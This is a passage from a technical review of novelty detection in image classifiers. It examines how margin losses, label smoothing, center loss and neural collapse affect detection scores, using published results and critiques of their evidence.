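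On ImageNet-30, Noh and colleagues compared their method with CSI, a contrastive method that uses rotated images as negatives. They used only the last block because the early blocks were no better than guessing at separating rotated training images from upright ones. Their average AUROC on eight novel datasets was 92.5%, against 93.6% for CSI. That is a small loss for avoiding contrastive training, although the gap on food photographs was 6.6 points.

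Neither paper tests a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, so both leave open how well cosine softmax detects inputs like the fox.

A similar loss is popular for detecting faulty machines by sound. Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2023), in *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?*, prove that minimizing such a loss also minimizes the squared distance between features and their class centers. A network could minimize that distance alone by giving every recording the same feature, which would be useless. Training it to tell several classes apart prevents this and also teaches it to ignore factory noise that all the classes share. Despite the title, they set the margin to zero and adjust only the scale.

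### Tests that include a margin

In *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, Lin and Xu (2019) tested CosFace on requests to voice assistants. They left some types of request out of training, then tried to detect them with the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbors. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections, as percentages averaged over ten runs.

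| Dataset | Share of request types known | Ordinary softmax | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (varied requests) | 25% | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS | 50% | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS | 75% | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| ATIS (flight requests) | 25% | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS | 50% | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS | 75% | 38.9 | 39.6 |

The gains were large on SNIPS, where the request types have little in common, and small on ATIS, where all requests concern flights. The prototype losses were also weak on novel inputs that resemble the known classes. Lin and Xu replaced ordinary softmax with cosines and added a margin at the same time, so the cosines alone might explain the gains.

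In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025) tested ArcFace on novel classes that are hard to tell from the known ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 12 classes of zooplankton or 40 of phytoplankton and used further classes as the novel ones. The ArcFace detector compares each image with 100 stored images per class and rejects the image if the highest cosine is too low. They compared it with OpenMax, which adjusts class scores using distances from class means, and class anchor clustering, which pulls each class toward a fixed point. The table gives the percentage of novel images that each method rejected, using either one threshold for all classes or a separate threshold for each class.

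| Method | Zooplankton, one threshold | Zooplankton, per class | Phytoplankton, one threshold | Phytoplankton, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 64.8 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Class anchor clustering | 75.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| ArcFace | 72.4 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 80.1 |

ArcFace ranked first, second or last depending on the dataset and the thresholds. The standard deviations, over five choices of novel classes, were 17 to 20 points for zooplankton and 5 to 10 for phytoplankton, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The thresholds also differed in strictness. With separate thresholds for zooplankton, ArcFace rejected fewer novel images but correctly accepted more familiar ones (96.2% against 93.8%). AUROC would have avoided this problem, but Kareinen and colleagues don't report it. They also chose the threshold settings using validation images that included unknown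 classes, and a real user may not have such images.

These experiments support training on cosines, but they don't show that a margin improves novelty detection, because none of them compares cosine softmax with and without a margin while keeping the novelty score fixed.

### Setting the scale and the margin

The settings that work for faces don't transfer reliably. Techapanurak and colleagues also tried fixed scales, with resized Tiny ImageNet as the novel dataset. At $s=64$, AUROC was 95.7% for CIFAR-100 but only 87.1% for CIFAR-10, below the ordinary softmax score. At $s=32$, it was 89.0% for CIFAR-100 and 96.5% for CIFAR-10.

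Wang and colleagues derive a minimum scale. If a perfectly placed image is to get a probability of at least $P$ with $C$ classes and no margin, then

$$s \ge \frac{C-1}{C}\log\frac{(C-1)P}{1-P}.$$

For $P=0.99$, this gives a minimum of 6.1 with ten classes and 13.9 with 10,575. A margin raises the minimum because it lowers the correct logit. With ten classes and a CosFace margin of 0.35, the minimum is 8.9.

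Published settings vary widely. *TEMPEST* (2026), which identifies drivers with ArcFace, chose a scale of 20.25 and a margin of 0.21 radians by automatic search on held-out training data. Kareinen and colleagues, who classify plankton, used a scale of 2.39 and a margin of 0.95. With 40 classes, their settings give even a perfectly placed image a probability of only about 0.10 for its correct class, so the loss keeps pulling images toward their class centers. The network still classified 98.2% of known phytoplankton correctly, but such settings could tighten clusters more than a detector needs.

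Wilkinghoff and Kurth explain that raising the margin has a similar effect to lowering the scale, since both keep the probability low even at narrow angles, which can prevent training from converging. They therefore use AdaCos, a face recognition method that has no margin and adjusts the scale during training. AdaCos initially sets the scale to $\sqrt{2}\log(C-1)$, which is 3.1 for ten classes and 6.5 for a hundred, and then recalculates it for each batch from the median angle between features and their class vectors.

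Too large a margin can stop training from converging. At the start, features are about 90 degrees from every weight vector, so the correct class has a cosine of about zero. CosFace lowers this to −0.35 and ArcFace to −0.48. SphereFace cannot use $\cos 4\theta$ directly, because at 90 degrees it equals 1, the value for a perfect match. It uses a function that keeps decreasing as the angle grows and equals −3 at 90 degrees, so Liu and colleagues had to mix in ordinary softmax early in training. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) describes the later additive margins of CosFace and ArcFace as more stable in practice. Deng and colleagues trained SphereFace without difficulty after reducing its multiplier from 4 to 1.35.

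The CosFace margin also has an upper limit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, face accuracy stopped improving at a margin of 0.35, and training failed above 0.45. If every feature lies exactly on its class's weight vector, the largest possible margin is one minus the highest cosine between any two weight vectors. This is 1.11 for a ten-class simplex and 1.01 for a hundred-class simplex. The limit is lower when there are too many classes for the available dimensions (0.29 for eight classes on a circle) or when a network places related classes close together. If the leopard and tiger vectors are 45 degrees apart, a feature on the leopard vector cannot meet a margin above 0.29 for that pair. To meet a larger margin, it must move off the leopard vector, away from the tigers, which works against a compact cluster.

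Wang and colleagues also warn that too large a margin makes training more sensitive to noisy data. If a fox is mislabeled as a dog, cosine softmax only requires it to be just on the dog side of the boundary, but a margin loss pulls it well into the dog cluster, where it can make other foxes look familiar. When labels are unreliable or many classes are similar, it is safer to start with no margin, choose the scale by accuracy on held-out familiar images, and add a small margin only if it improves detection with the same novelty score.

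## Why label smoothing tightens clusters yet can harm detection

A margin tightens clusters by demanding a wider gap between the correct logit and the others. Label smoothing tightens them by putting a limit on that gap. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for the rest. Smoothing changes the target for class $c$ to

$$s_c = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[c=y] + \frac{\alpha}{C}.$$

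With the common setting $\alpha=0.1$ and ten classes, the training target for a dog image is a probability of 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for every other class. Smoothing often raises accuracy slightly, so many ImageNet training recipes include it by default. People who download a pretrained network may not know that it was trained with smoothed labels.

### What smoothing adds to the loss

The smoothed loss is the cross-entropy between the new target and the network's output, $-\sum_c s_c \log p(c \mid x)$. By the softmax formula, $\log p(c \mid x) = \ell_c - \log\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. Since the targets sum to 1, substituting gives

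$$L = \log\sum_j e^{\ell_j} - (1-\alpha)\,\ell_y - \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_c \ell_c = \Big[-\ell_y + \log\sum_j e^{\ell_j}\Big] + \alpha\,(\ell_y - \bar\ell),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean logit. The bracket is ordinary cross-entropy. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, analyze smoothing through the extra term, which penalizes the true-class logit for exceeding the average. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the others, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(C/\alpha - C + 1)$, which is 4.5 for ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$.

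The gradient of the extra term is $\alpha(1-1/C)$ for the true-class logit and $-\alpha/C$ for every other logit. With the same settings, the term pushes the true logit down with a weight of 0.09 and each other logit up with a weight of 0.01. The table applies this to two dog images, one the network classifies correctly and one it mistakes for a cat.

| | Classified as dog | Classified as cat |
|---|---|---|
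| Dog logit | 6 | 2 |
| Cat logit | 2 | 6 |
| Each of the other eight logits | 0 | 0 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Extra term in the loss | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Effect of the extra term on the top logit | down, 0.09 | up, 0.01 |

Cross-entropy alone would push the top logit of the correctly classified image up with a weight of 0.037, but smoothing pushes it down with a weight of 0.053. For the misclassified image, smoothing reduces the downward push on the cat logit from 0.963 to 0.953. Both predictions start with equal confidence, but smoothing lowers confidence in the correct one and slightly weakens the push against the mistake. If a new dog image ends up at the target of 0.91 and a mistake stays at 0.963, no threshold on the softmax probability can accept the correct prediction and reject the mistake.

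Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, extend the argument to images whose true class is uncertain. If a prediction is wrong with probability $P_{\text{error}}$, smoothing pushes its top logit down with an average weight of

$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{C}.$$

In the ten-class example this is 0.085 for a prediction with a 5% chance of error and 0.03 for one with a 60% chance.

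This argument concerns training images, and a network that classifies all of them correctly has no mistakes for smoothing to treat differently. To explain worse detection, the imbalance must therefore carry over to new images. Xia and colleagues found that it does: among test images with the same top softmax probability, their smoothed networks gave mistakes a higher top logit than correct predictions. Networks trained without smoothing gave mistakes and correct predictions about the same top logit.

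### Tighter clusters and shorter features

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) plotted the features of networks trained with label smoothing in two dimensions and found that training images of the same class formed tight clusters. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, measured the effect with the neural collapse metrics. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 for 800 epochs, without augmentation and with $\alpha=0.05$. With smoothing, the features collapsed toward their class means sooner and further (NC1), and the class means came closer to a simplex (NC2). At any level of NC1, the class means of the smoothed networks were also closer to a simplex.

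The equal targets for the wrong classes explain the last finding. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum only when all the wrong classes have equal logits, which favors equal angles between classes. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't constrain how the wrong classes share the remaining probability, so a dog image can have a higher cat logit than truck logit. Guo and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model that treats the features as free variables, that smoothing makes the loss surface more evenly curved near its minimum. Gradient descent converges faster on such a surface.

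Smoothing also shortened the features and weight vectors, since a limited gap between logits doesn't require long vectors. Some of the tightening may therefore come from all distances shrinking together. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images, Zhou and colleagues measured an average distance within classes of 0.331 without smoothing and 0.254 with it. But the average distance between all images also fell, from 0.595 to 0.472, so the ratio of the two fell only from 0.56 to 0.54. On the training images the ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.53, so relative to the distance between all images, the clusters tightened much more on the training images than on the new ones that a detector has to accept.

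Tight clusters can also contain misclassified images. When Guo and colleagues followed misclassified CIFAR-10 test images through training, the images' features moved closer to the mean of the wrong class, and the network became more confident in the wrong answer. They use this to explain a result on calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Smoothing improved calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but after they rescaled each network's logits by its best temperature, the smoothed networks were worse calibrated on all three datasets. People often use smoothing to improve calibration, but good calibration is little evidence of good detection, which depends only on how a score ranks images.

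### Rejecting the network's own mistakes

Selective classification means rejecting inputs the network is likely to misclassify. It differs from novelty detection in what counts as a correct rejection. If a CIFAR-10 network mistakes a blurred dog for a cat, a selective classifier should reject the image, but a novelty detector should still accept it.

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes, changing only the amount of label smoothing. They ranked predictions by maximum softmax probability. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks could not reject any predictions, but it made the ranking worse for all three networks. When only 1% of accepted ImageNet predictions were allowed to be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost no images.

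They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted each network's predictions on the 10% of images where its confidence was highest. The table shows how many of these roughly 9,090 predictions per network were wrong.

| Smoothing | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
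| $\alpha=0.1$ | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

For ResNet-50, the mildest smoothing nearly tripled the number of accepted mistakes, and most of the added ones were sketches. Smoothing therefore does the most damage on images unlike the training images. It could plausibly harm novelty detection too, but this result doesn't show that, because a sketch of a dog still belongs to a known class. Xia and colleagues leave novelty detection to future work.

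### Rejecting unknown classes

Xu, Lee and colleagues tested novelty detection directly in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). They held out some classes as unknown, for example four of CIFAR-10's ten, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, averaged over five such tasks. GradNorm is a score based on the size of the network's gradients.

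| Score | No smoothing | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| Largest logit | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Energy | 29.8 | 38.6 |
| ViM | 29.7 | 39.0 |
| GradNorm | 43.5 | 38.5 |

Without smoothing, the energy score beats the softmax score by nine points. With smoothing, every score in the table has an FPR95 of about 39%, probably because smoothing fixes the size of the logits and equalizes those of the wrong classes. If the logits average zero and those of the wrong classes are all equal, the largest logit determines both the softmax probability and the energy, so the three scores rank images identically.

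Label smoothing did some harm that the softmax score's unchanged FPR95 does not show. Xu and colleagues also report OSCR, which measures correct classification of familiar images and rejection of novel ones together, over all thresholds. With the softmax score, smoothing lowered OSCR from 89.7% to 85.5%, even though ordinary accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.0%. The effect on FPR95 varied by dataset. With the energy score, smoothing raised FPR95 from 41.0% to 53.5% on the CIFAR-10 splits, but only from 75.5% to 76.1% on Tiny ImageNet. On the house-number splits, the softmax score's FPR95 improved from 29.1% to 20.4%.

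The largest drop came from photographs of diseased rice leaves, with six known conditions and four unknown ones. Training a ResNet-50 with label smoothing lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 92.4% to 81.2% but raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.3%, so selecting the network by accuracy would have picked the worse detector.

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also found that smoothing always made detection worse, and that more smoothing did more harm. Some detectors are trained on example outliers, with equal probability for every class as the target. The paper explains that smoothing mixes a little of that target into the targets for familiar images, which makes them look more like outliers.

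### Better results with nearest neighbors

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a score based on the distance to the closest training image, measured at several layers and averaged after rescaling. They used $\alpha=0.1$ and tested 31 pairs of a training set and a novel dataset. Some of the novel datasets were flipped versions of the familiar images. Smoothing raised the AUROC in 26 of the 31 pairs. For a network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the novel dataset, the AUROC rose from 72.2% to 85.5%.

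They argue that smoothing pulls familiar images toward the training data faster than it pulls novel ones, and their plots of nearest-neighbor distances show this for two pairs of datasets. They also prove that this unequal pull improves the nearest-neighbor score. The proof assumes the pull is unequal, so the evidence that smoothing makes it so comes from the experiments.

Those experiments used very small networks, with three to five layers, trained for at most 20 epochs. The results on CIFAR-10 were poor with or without smoothing. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose from 57.3% to 59.8%, still below the 63.3% of the softmax score without smoothing. For house numbers, it was 38%, worse than guessing. A ResNet trained for hundreds of epochs produces tightly clustered features without smoothing, so the gains may not carry over to it.

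### Logits, features and distances

The logits of a network trained with label smoothing can still contain useful information that a confidence score misses. Bahri and colleagues also measured nearest-neighbor distances between the logit vectors alone, and smoothing helped in all seven dataset pairs they list. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for training and Japanese characters as the novel data, this AUROC rose from 92.7% to 97.3%. These results are hard to explain if smoothing simply damages the logits, which confidence scores use, and improves the features, which distance scores use.

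A confidence score rejects an image only if its confidence is too low, whereas a distance score can also reject one whose confidence is unusually high. Suppose smoothing gives every dog image a gap of about 4.5 between the dog logit and the others, and a fox image has a gap of 8. The top probability is 0.91 for the dogs and 0.997 for the fox, so the softmax score ranks the fox as more familiar than any dog. If both sets of logits average zero, the fox is 3.3 away from the dogs in logit space. A nearest-neighbor score rejects the fox if the dogs lie much closer together than that.

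This advantage depends on vector length. The fox's logits point in exactly the same direction as the dogs', so L2 normalization would move the fox onto the dog cluster. Bahri and colleagues did not normalize, so their results don't establish that smoothing helps the nearest-neighbor score of Sun and colleagues, which uses normalized vectors and is the version most people now use.

Smoothing may also harm the features. Xu and colleagues saw tighter familiar classes alongside worse detection, and suspect that novel images land inside the tight clusters. They didn't test a nearest-neighbor score, which could have checked this. Zhou and colleagues found indirect evidence of lost information when they froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to the networks' features on other datasets. Smoothing lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 64.5% on bird species and from 91.0% to 84.8%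 on flowers. The smoothed features had evidently lost details that distinguish bird species, and a novelty detector may need such details too.

Settling the question would require training several pairs of modern networks that differ only in $\alpha$, then testing each on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs using softmax, energy and nearest-neighbor scores, with and without L2 normalization. If smoothing hurt only the confidence scores, the features would be sound. If it also hurt the nearest-neighbor scores, the features would be the likely cause. Another test would freeze the smoothed features and retrain only the classification layer with ordinary cross-entropy. If the softmax score recovered, the original classification layer would be the cause.

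### Remedies and their measured effects

Logit normalization after training leaves the network unchanged, unlike LogitNorm, which changes the training loss. Cattelan and Silva proposed it in 2024 for selective classification. It subtracts the mean logit, divides by a norm, and takes the largest result as the score:

$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{\ell_c-\bar\ell}{\left(\sum_j |\ell_j-\bar\ell|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

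Xia and colleagues chose $p$ from the whole numbers 1 to 8 using held-out labeled images. The score penalizes a high top logit when a rival logit is also high. With $p=2$, ten classes and the other eight logits at zero, top logits of 6 and 3 score 0.84, while 9 and 6 score 0.77. Softmax reverses this order, giving top probabilities of 0.93 and 0.95. Since smoothed networks tend to give mistakes higher top logits, the score moves mistakes down the ranking. Using it brought smoothed networks close to unsmoothed ones at rejecting errors, and made little difference to networks trained without smoothing.

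These results concern selective classification, and the formula has a weakness when used for novelty detection. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, the score does not depend on the gap. The dogs with a gap of 4.5 and the fox with a gap of 8 would all score 0.95. Normalization would remove the fox's advantage over the dogs but would not separate the fox from the dogs.

Adaptive label smoothing, from Xu and colleagues, changes the training instead. It adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy on the standard deviation of the wrong classes' probabilities, but only for images that the network classifies correctly. The wrong classes' probabilities still become equal, but the top probability can approach 1. On the five tasks, the method lowered average FPR95 from 38.8% to 36.0% with the softmax score and from 29.8% to 29.4% with energy. It avoids the harm of ordinary smoothing, but with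 energy, the better of the two scores, it barely improves on plain cross-entropy.

MaxSup replaces the true-class logit in the extra term with the largest logit, whichever class that belongs to:

$$\alpha\left(\max_c \ell_c - \bar\ell\right).$$

For the dog mistaken for a cat, MaxSup pushes the cat logit down with a weight of 0.09, whereas label smoothing pushes it up with a weight of 0.01. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured 76.4% accuracy without smoothing, 76.9% with it and 77.7% with MaxSup. MaxSup also kept more variation within classes, with an average distance of 0.300 on validation images, compared with 0.254 for smoothing. On bird species, it recovered about half of the accuracy lost to smoothing, reaching 67.3%.

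Zhou and colleagues did not test MaxSup on unknown classes. MaxSup has the same loss as ordinary label smoothing when the network's prediction is correct, so it can do little for a network that makes almost no training errors, as is common on CIFAR-10. It is more likely to help on large, difficult training sets.

### Using a pretrained network that was smoothed

The training code is the best place to check whether a network was trained with label smoothing, because papers don't always mention it. Xia and colleagues list EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin, ConvNeXt and various torchvision models among those that were. If the code isn't available, one can plot the top softmax probabilities of correctly classified training images. A peak near 0.9 rather than 1 suggests smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$, although recipes that blend images and their labels can also lower these probabilities.

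A distance score on the features is a good starting point for novelty detection with a smoothed network. Testing on novel data kept separate from the final test can show whether to normalize the features. The softmax and energy scores are still useful baselines because the evidence for distances comes from small networks. Retraining only the classification layer with ordinary cross-entropy is a reasonable next step that takes little compute, though it cannot restore details missing from the features. Logit normalization has the better evidence for rejecting the network's own mistakes, and choosing $p$ requires only labeled familiar images. Smoothing is best left out when training a new network mainly for detection, unless a comparison using the intended score favors it.

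## How much collapse to ask for, and in which layer

Label smoothing, margins and prototype losses all tighten the clusters, which has sometimes helped detection and sometimes harmed it. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue for strongly collapsing the classes in a projector, placed between the encoder (the main network) and the classification layer, while keeping the encoder's features varied. They use the projector for detection and the encoder for transfer, which here means learning the novel classes later. To measure transfer, they freeze the features and train a small classifier on them to recognize the classes of a new dataset, such as species of flowers.

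### An entropy term and a frozen projector

As classes shrink toward points, the entropy of the feature distribution falls without limit, so a penalty on low entropy works against collapse. Harun and colleagues estimate the entropy from the distance between each image in a batch and its nearest neighbor. With normalized encoder features $z_n$ and a batch of $N$ images, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\ne n}\|z_n-z_i\|.$$

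The training loss is cross-entropy plus 0.05 times a penalty of $-\log d$, where $d$ is the distance from an image to its nearest neighbor in the batch. The derivative of $-\log d$ is $-1/d$, so the penalty pushes two images 0.1 apart ten times as hard as two images 1 apart. A batch of 512 contains about five images from each of 100 classes. Once the classes have formed, an image's nearest neighbor usually belongs to the same class, so the penalty mostly spreads out images within classes.

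The projector has two layers, which take the feature from 512 entries to 2,048 and back to 512. Harun and colleagues set the weights of both layers to a simplex ETF and never train them. They normalize the output and pass it to an ordinary trainable classification layer. They reason that collapsed layers approach a simplex anyway, so fixing one in advance should not reduce accuracy.

That argument does not explain why the projector would tighten clusters. The paper uses the standard formula for a simplex ETF, which gives a square matrix. Multiplying a feature by that matrix subtracts the average entry from every entry and, with 512 entries, lengthens the result by 0.1%, so two dog features would stay about as far apart as before. (The real layers are not square, so anyone reimplementing them has to adapt the formula.) Any tightening must come from how the encoder and classification layer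 train around the frozen weights, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

### Results on ImageNet-100

Harun and colleagues trained VGG17, a 17-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet-100 and tested it on eight novel datasets. The table compares an ordinary VGG17 with the two parts of the modified one. FPR95 and transfer error are averages in percent.

| | Ordinary network | Modified, encoder | Modified, projector |
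|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| FPR95, energy score | 94.9 | 87.6 | 65.1 |
| Transfer error | 49.5 | 41.9 | 66.4 |

The less collapsed encoder transferred much better than the projector but was much worse at detecting novel images. Classification accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 87.8% for the ordinary network.

Freezing the projector accounts for less than a third of the 30-point drop in FPR95. With a trainable projector and everything else unchanged, FPR95 had already fallen to 74.0%. The network with the trainable projector also classified only 84.9% of familiar images correctly, so the frozen version may detect novelty better partly because it is a better classifier.

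The ordinary networks did suspiciously badly. The ordinary ResNet-18 had an FPR95 of 97.4%, which is worse than the 95% expected from a score that ignored the image. Energy was the only score tested, and all the networks were trained with label smoothing of 0.1. That combination also did poorly in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Smoothing could explain part of the problem, but probably not all of it. Testing a softmax or nearest-neighbor score on the same ordinary networks would have shown how much of the gain comes from fixing a weak baseline.

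The novel datasets also contain some known classes. ImageNet-100 has about twenty dog breeds, including Chihuahuas and boxers, and one of the eight novel datasets consists of pet cats and dogs. Another contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Accepting a photograph of a Chihuahua as known is correct, but the test counts it as an error. This inflates the FPR95 of every network in the comparison.

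Most of the encoder's transfer advantage over the ordinary VGG17 seems to come from group normalization, which treats each image separately. Harun and colleagues used it in place of batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the whole batch. When they put batch normalization back, the encoder's transfer error rose from 41.9% to 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's. The entropy term lowered transfer error by only 2.7 points. On the other two architectures in the main comparison, the full method lowered transfer error by 1.7 points (ResNet-18) and less than 0.1 points (ViT-T, a small vision transformer).

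### Does stronger collapse cause better detection?

Harun and colleagues base their claim partly on a comparison of layers within VGG17, where stronger collapse went with lower detection error (a correlation of 0.77). But later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse. For example, they separate the classes better, which could improve detection by itself.

Comparing the same layer in different networks is more informative. The table lists nine versions of the modified VGG17 from the paper's ablations, ordered from the most collapsed projector to the least.

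| Version | NC1 of projector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification layer also frozen as a simplex | 0.09 | 69.5 |
| No entropy term | 0.26 | 67.5 |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.32 | 69.7 |
| Batch normalization | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4 |
| Default | 0.39 | 65.1 |
| Entropy weight doubled | 0.43 | 65.9 |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0 |
| No L2 normalization | 0.58 | 68.9 |

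The correlation between the two columns is 0.06, or 0.12 without the one-layer projector. The most collapsed version is more than four points worse than the default, and the one-layer projector is 22 points worse with nearly the same NC1. Adding the entropy term made the projector less collapsed and detection slightly better. Harun and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but there is no evidence here that lowering NC1 reliably improves detection.

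On the ViT-T transformer, the method also lowered FPR95, from 90.2% to 83.2%, even though collapse weakened (NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75). More than half of the improvement came from a single novel dataset, CIFAR-100. The experiments are much stronger evidence for using different layers for detection and transfer than for maximizing collapse.

### Adding a center loss

Center loss asks for compactness directly. It adds the squared distance between each feature and a center $c_y$ for its class to cross-entropy:

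$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|h_i-c_{y_i}\|^2.$$

*Learning image representations for anomaly detection* (2022) uses a version of center loss to find abnormal tissue in drug development. The centers move during training, and small and large classes have equal influence. Unlike NC1, center loss falls if the network shrinks all its features, so a low value does not guarantee clusters that are tight relative to the gaps between them.

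*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that center loss makes detection worse. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, took features from two depths, and normalized them before computing a Mahalanobis distance. A small calibration network then combined this distance with the highest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the softmax output. The table gives AUROC and accuracy in percent for one run of each version.

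| | With center loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 dissimilar classes | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Random noise | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Average AUROC | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Accuracy | 93.4 | 93.1 |

The average gap is 1.2 points. Ray repeated only the version with center loss, and over five runs its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 1.2 points, as much as the gap. The run without center loss beat all five runs with it, but one run isn't enough to tell how often that would happen. The evidence is somewhat stronger on CIFAR-100, where the run without center loss was 1.5 points above the five-run mean and the standard deviation was only 0.4 points.

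Ray trained the calibration network on 5,000 images of house numbers, which makes the result even harder to interpret. The test used other images from the same dataset, but house numbers were no longer an unknown kind of input. This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. When Ray trained the center-loss version's calibration network on noise alone, AUROC on house numbers rose slightly, from 91.6% to 92.2%, although the paper's text describes a decline. A larger problem is that the final score combines three signals. Without separate results for the Mahalanobis distance, we can't tell whether center loss damaged the features or only changed how well the calibration network could combine the signals.

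In Ray's measurements, center loss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. This is hard to reconcile with Ray's suggestion that center loss squeezes the space between clusters. The other suggestion, that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix unstable, is more plausible, and this instability would hurt the Mahalanobis score in particular. A nearest-neighbor score on the same two networks could have tested this.

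### Directions that training suppresses

Tight clusters can also harm detection by removing the directions in which novel inputs would stand out. The risk is greatest when all the training images come from one source, such as microscope slides of tissue. *Domain Feature Collapse* calls such a dataset single-domain and models training as the minimization of

$$I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another, and $x$, $z$ and $y$ are the image, its feature and its label. If the feature encodes domain information $x_d$, such as the look of a stained slide, the first term increases and the second stays the same, so the best feature has $I(x_d;z)=0$.

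Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, describe the same problem geometrically. As the spread within classes vanishes, the features lie almost entirely in the subspace that the class means span. Yang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th main direction. Two equal shares give a rank of 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. In six of their eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's features was within about 15% of the number of classes, although the features had 2,048 entries.

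They then bound how well a nearest-neighbor score can work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between familiar and novel features inside the class subspace, and let $\tau^2$ be the average squared length of the part outside it. Their theorem bounds the distance between the two score distributions by $\varepsilon+4\tau^2$. The second term should be proportional to $\tau$ rather than $\tau^2$, as a step in the proof indicates, because the score is an unsquared distance. Even with this correction, the score cannot separate novel features from familiar ones if the novel features look familiar inside the subspace and barely leave it.

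But another score may detect a novel input even if its feature barely leaves the class subspace. Suppose tissue features have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction outside that subspace, and the feature of a handwritten digit is off by 0.1 in that direction. If the digit's distance to its nearest neighbors would otherwise be 0.3, the shift raises it only to 0.32. The same shift is ten standard deviations, so it adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

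The experiments fit this picture better than they fit a complete loss of domain information. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a ResNet-50 trained on kidney tissue averaged an FPR95 of 76.6% with the softmax score and 3.8% with the Mahalanobis score on images from other domains. (Both papers use the second definition of FPR95, which counts rejected familiar inputs.) If the features had contained no domain information, no score computed from them could have done so well. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure mutual information directly. Yang and colleagues also found that novel features extended further outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 trials on the six strongly collapsed datasets.

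Detection can also fail when features don't have low rank. Features of rock photographs kept an effective rank about 62 times the number of classes, yet in *Domain Feature Collapse* the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 44.2% on them, far worse than on kidney tissue. The rock dataset has only about 1,500 training images, which may matter more than the geometry of its features. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) nevertheless attributes detectors' failures on simple images to the compression that comes with neural collapse, and proposes treating the main directions of the features separately from the rest.

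### Borrowing the missing directions from a pretrained network

*Domain Feature Collapse* handles the problem with a second network at test time. A frozen DINOv2, trained on a wide variety of images, computes the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image. If the distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images, the image counts as novel. All other images go to a detector built on the trained classifier. With nearest neighbors as the second detector, this filter lowered average FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. For classes held out from the same domain, FPR95 stayed at about 64%.

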